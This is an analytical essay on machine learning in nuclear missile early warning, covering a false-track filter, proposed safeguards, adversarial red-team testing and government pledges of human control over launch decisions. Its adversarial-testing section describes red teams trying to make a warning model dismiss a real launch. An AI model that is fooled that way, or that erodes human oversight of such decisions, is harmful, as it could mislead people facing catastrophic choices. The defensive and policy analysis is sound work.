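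The strength of the claim that the filter lost no real events depends on how many the study included, which Sodders does not report. If the study had the same mix as daily operations, about 83 of the 100,000 tracks were real. A filter that wrongly discarded 3.5 percent of real missiles would have about a 5 percent chance of keeping all 83. The developers may have included extra real tracks, which would make the result stronger.

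The published counts are also hard to reconcile. Sodders's figures imply about five real events a month, but Hayes cites six to 20 missiles in a single quiet shift at Buckley. The Space Force may be counting something other than individual missiles. A test that could rule out a miss rate above 1 percent needs about 300 real launches, which would take less than a month to collect at Hayes's rate and four and a half years at Sodders's.

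McCorvey wanted to reduce what operators must read until "all they have to do is make the final decision." But operators cannot correct a mistake about a track they never see. Moving doubtful tracks to the bottom of a list would be safer than deleting them, though it would save operators less work. Sodders does not say whether operators can still call up the discarded tracks.

### Benefits that are still proposals

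Agahi suggests that AI could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with the signatures of known missiles. This might have helped in 1983, when a Soviet satellite registered sunlight as rocket flames, if the software had also been trained to recognize glare. It would help less with a new missile whose signature nobody has recorded. A signature also cannot show what a rocket is carrying. Russia's Dnepr, which launched satellites until 2015, was a converted ballistic missile, so its exhaust would have looked much like a weapon's.

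Agahi also suggests using AI to detect faulty sensors from unusual patterns in their readings, since technical failures have caused several false alarms. But the sensors were working properly during the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, so software that monitored only the sensors would have found nothing wrong. To catch those errors, it would also have had to monitor the messages leaving NORAD's computers. NORAD added that check in 1980 without machine learning.

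The most attractive promise of AI in early warning is more time for the president to think. In Blair's timeline, officers report their first confidence level three minutes after a satellite detects the missile. If software cut this to one minute and every later briefing came two minutes earlier, the president would have four or five minutes to weigh the options, instead of the two or three that Lewis estimates.

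Those extra minutes would come before most of the evidence arrives. Ground radars would still pick up the missiles between minutes 10 and 15, because faster software does not change when a missile rises above the horizon. The president would have longer to consider a warning based on infrared data alone.

### The case against

Commanders may use the saved time to act faster. The Space Force accepted a new radar in Alaska for operations in December 2025, and USSF Combat Forces Command's *Combat Forces Command Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) operational acceptance* lists "shortening reaction time" among its benefits. That makes sense for missile defense, where an interceptor must launch quickly, but rushing a decision about nuclear retaliation would be dangerous. Daryl Kimball warned in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), remarks published by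 the Arms Control Association, that a faster tempo could weaken human oversight of nuclear decisions and of the plans that support them.

A second objection is that no real test cases of a nuclear attack exist, so a filter's success with real launches is only weak evidence that a model could recognize one.

Learned models may also fail in unexpected ways. Engineers can read the rules of older warning software and work out which inputs will cross a threshold, but they can't do this reliably with a large neural network. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warns that such a system could reach false conclusions that appear accurate. The article *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) identifies benefits in predictive maintenance and operational planning, but treats some of the risks as inherent in machine learning. If so, better engineering would reduce those risks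 but not eliminate them.

A supporter of AI could reply that people using older software also make mistakes, especially when they must sort hundreds of tracks a day, and this is a good argument for the filter. A fair test would compare the errors of the whole warning chain with and without a model, but no government has published that comparison. The head of STRATCOM said in March 2026, in a statement Kimball quotes, that AI and machine learning are "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help interpret vast amounts of data. The quoted passage does not specifically mention missile warning.

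### What each safeguard stops

| Safeguard | What it can stop | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Two types of sensor | Glare, clutter or a false signal that fools one type | Errors added after fusion; an intruder in shared computers |
| Older system running in parallel | The new model's own mistakes | A false signal that both systems accept |
| Data provenance | Outdated records; one source counted several times | Accurate records of staged events; flags that commanders override |
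| An "unknown" answer | Guesses on doubtful data | Errors the model makes with high confidence |
| Adversarial testing | Attacks that the testers think of | New attacks; known flaws that nobody fixes |
| Drills with false inputs | Blind trust in displays; confusing procedures | Mistakes that people make only under real fear |
| Human confirmation | Errors that separate evidence exposes | Errors in evidence that the person and the model share |

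Running the old system alongside the new one is probably the easiest safeguard to add. Sodders writes that the false-track filter would not disrupt the existing algorithms, so the Space Force could compare the two on every launch. Officers would need a rule for when the two disagree, because the older system would add no protection if they always believed the newer one. They would also need to keep practicing with the older system, or it would be of little use when the newer one failed. A provision in the Senate's draft defense bill for fiscal 2027 would have the Pentagon study how AI affects the retention of essential military skills.

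Data provenance is a record of where each piece of information came from, who changed it and when someone last checked it. A provenance label that stayed with the report on the Chinese ship would have shown commanders that its central claim came from a chatbot. But commanders can ignore a label, as they reportedly did before the Minab strike. A label is more likely to work if the software blocks an unchecked record until a named person accepts responsibility for it, although this takes time.

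#### Letting a model answer "unknown"

A model forced to choose between "attack" and "no attack" will guess when the evidence is poor. Designers can give it a third answer and set the limits by cost. Let p be the model's estimated probability of an attack, F the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a missed attack and U the cost of answering "unknown", which includes the time a person then spends investigating. If correct answers cost nothing, the expected costs are

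- (1 − p) × F for "attack"
- p × M for "no attack"
- U for "unknown"

Let p be the probability of an attack, and let U, F and M be the penalties for referring a case to a person, raising a false alarm and missing an attack. The model should answer "attack" only if p is above 1 − U/F, and "no attack" only if p is below U/M. With U = 1, F = 20 and M = 100, it would report an attack above 95 percent, dismiss the warning below 1 percent and refer anything in between to a person.

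The rule fails when p is wrong. The Air Force's missile-recognition program of 2021 was "confidently wrong" about images from an unfamiliar angle, so it might never have returned "unknown". Designers can add a separate test that measures how far an input is from the training data, but these tests miss some unfamiliar inputs. In a crisis, when much of the data would look unusual, even a test that works could send officers more cases than they could handle.

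#### Testing against an adversary

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has a program called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) to build a team that attacks military AI systems to find their weaknesses. DARPA says researchers usually test such attacks in far more controlled conditions than a battlefield offers, so the security risks of AI systems in the field "remain largely unknown." Nathaniel Bastian, the program's manager, said nobody has a well-developed way to test AI systems already in use.

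DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes the program's test systems as a ground vehicle with cameras and lidar and a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras. The attacking team must consider attacks on several sensors and can combine cyber intrusion with physical tricks, such as altered objects. DARPA will also vary how much the attackers know about each system, which could help settle whether secrecy protects military models as well as officials hope.

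The results will not carry over directly to missile warning, because neither vehicle resembles a satellite that watches for rocket plumes, but the method could carry over. A similar team could try to make a warning model dismiss a real launch, first with no inside knowledge and later with a copy of the model. If the team found no weakness, that would be only modest reassurance, since a foreign government could spend years looking for one.

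#### Drills with deliberately false data

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched pictures resembling baggage X-rays for tools. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did. Airports counter this by inserting images of weapons into real scans and telling the screener afterward which ones were fake.

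Warning officers could have similar drills, in which one sensor reports a missile and the other does not, or a model gives glare a high score. Commanders could then measure how often officers notice the error. Sodders describes a proposed spacecraft, Project Paladin, whose payloads would recreate scenarios for sensors on the ground and in space. This would test more of the warning chain than loading data into a computer, because the test would begin at the sensor.

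It is also riskier, because every later link will treat the data as real. The false warnings in November 1979 and in Hawaii in 2018 both began with tests or drills. Warning everyone in advance reduces that danger, but people who expect a false input will look for one. A sensible compromise is to surprise the officers under test while a separate group knows which data are false and can stop the exercise at once. Officers who get used to surprise drills might still mistake a real attack for another drill.

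#### Time and evidence for a human decision

A person who checks a model needs both separate evidence and enough time to examine it. In Blair's timeline, a president who waited for radars to confirm a Russian land-based attack would have two to seven minutes left. If the missile came from a nearby submarine, there might be no time left.

Leaders could gain far more time by not relying on missiles that they must launch before the enemy's warheads arrive. American submarines at sea could still retaliate after an attack. The objection is that the United States might lose its land-based missiles, and an enemy who expected this might be more willing to attack them. The strength of this objection depends on whether submarines alone would deter an attack, which cannot be settled by improving software.

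### Fail-safe reviews

In a study based on interviews with 32 experts, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and other catastrophic risks, raised the concern that keeping a "human in the loop" may be necessary but not enough, because AI and other technologies can make the information people rely on less reliable.

Isabelle Williams, a senior director at NTI, extended the argument in September 2026 in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*. She writes that AI already supports intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations, so it can affect how leaders detect threats and judge an enemy's intentions before they make any decision about nuclear weapons. She asks what human control means if leaders depend on AI-produced assessments, or if AI has shortened the time available so much that they need AI to keep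 up.

The Minab strike and the report on the Chinese ship support her first point, because people made the final decisions in both cases but relied on bad information. People also stopped the boarding of the ship, so human control is still worth having.

Williams recommends nuclear fail-safe reviews, in which independent experts periodically examine all of a country's nuclear forces and their supporting systems for anything that could lead to the accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use of a weapon. The United States held one in the early 1990s, led by the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick, and Congress ordered another in the defense act for fiscal 2022.

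Williams argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central, and that engineers can adequately test the technology. She adds that people who build advanced AI models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. A review team would therefore need both kinds of expertise.

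For a warning system, such a team would have to do more than check who can authorize a launch. It could trace a false report from a sensor to the president's briefing and record who could have stopped it, what evidence that person would have seen and how many seconds they would have had. It could also list every model in the chain, its training data and its suppliers to find parts that the satellite and radar systems share.

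Governments keep most review findings secret, so outsiders cannot check whether anyone acted on them. A periodic review can also go out of date as soon as a developer replaces the model. To prevent this, reviewers would have to specify which changes require a new review, and an independent office would have to enforce that requirement.

### What governments have promised about launch decisions

All five nuclear powers that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes have endorsed human control in some form, as have India and Pakistan. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their statements. The table compares the main American and international texts.

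| Commitment | What people must control or do | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Political promise |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political promise |
| US defense act for fiscal 2025, section 1638 | Take "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions | Statement of policy in US law |
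| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Not binding |
| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | "Informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions | Political promise |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026, as reported by the US Treasury secretary | Take part in military decisions that use AI | Political promise, with no published method |
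| Senate committee's draft defense bill, June 2026 | The decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Binding if Congress passes it and the president signs it |

Section 1638 states a policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards," including the checks that show whether an order really comes from a command authority, according to the text in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws. That passage sets no test for compliance, which makes the section weaker than it may first appear. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped draft the section, says the policy allows AI in early warning while keeping people in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

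President Biden's national security framework of October 2024 was stricter. It barred agencies from using AI to remove a human from actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions, and it allowed no waivers for prohibited uses, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. The Trump administration's report of May 2026 kept the key words and added that they apply "in all cases."

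The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft defense bill for fiscal 2027. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, writes that the draft would ban AI and autonomous systems from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, but the committee's draft would not. The House committee's version gave the Pentagon more discretion over autonomous weapons and military AI. On December 8, 2026, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text, which was not yet law. They did not say in their announcement whether it included the ban on AI launch decisions.

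The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. The UN lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that no nuclear-armed state voted in favor. Members "demand" human control in the Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), but the Assembly cannot legally compel states to comply.

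Britain and France thus voted against a text that approvingly quotes their own promise, so their votes did not necessarily mean they opposed human control. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's objection that a broader resolution on military AI could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology." Russia has separately objected to terms such as "meaningful human control" because international law does not define them. That objection to the wording is reasonable, although Russia could have proposed a definition.

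The UN held its first meeting on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as an informal exchange. The meeting grew out of resolution 80/58 and was a consultation on risks and opportunities rather than a negotiation.

In 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The later agreement between the United States and China covers far more decisions but requires less human control, because someone can be involved in a decision without controlling it. Neither side has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen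 (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

### Rules about the warning data

A president could follow every rule about launch decisions and still start a nuclear war because of a false warning. If a model mistook glare for missiles, officers accepted its score and the president ordered retaliation, humans would still have made and carried out the decision.

The word "informing" extends the American, British and French promises to earlier steps, closer to the data. Read broadly, it requires people to control everything that shapes what the president hears, including the confidence level that officers report at minute four. Under a narrow reading, an officer could comply by simply forwarding a model's score. The Arms Control Association notes that nuclear-armed states have no agreed definitions or guidelines for using AI in nuclear operations, and that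 the major ones are not discussing how to enforce the principle.

The UN resolution covers the whole command system, and its preamble mentions malfunction, intrusion, misleading outputs and shortened response times. But the resolution calls for "human control and oversight" without setting standards for accuracy, independent sensors or testing. A state could publish the policy the Assembly requests without changing its warning software.

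American law has more detailed rules about data, mostly outside nuclear policy. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* reports that Section 6602 of the defense act for fiscal 2026 requires intelligence agencies to "track and evaluate" the performance of their AI. This includes documenting a system's limitations, the origin of its data and its continuing tests, according to *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* by ARI, which lobbied for some of the act's AI provisions. These requirements could improve the intelligence that feeds into a warning, but they apply to intelligence agencies and may not cover the satellites, radars and command posts that produce the warning.

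The same act contains nearly two dozen AI provisions for the Pentagon itself. Many aim to speed up adoption, while others require standards and frameworks for how the department uses AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). The Senate committee's 2027 draft would add a repository of failures and near misses, which could help show how often AI errors like the one about the Chinese ship occur. The draft would also require tests in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt.

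DOT&E would have to make sure the systems work as expected in those conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.
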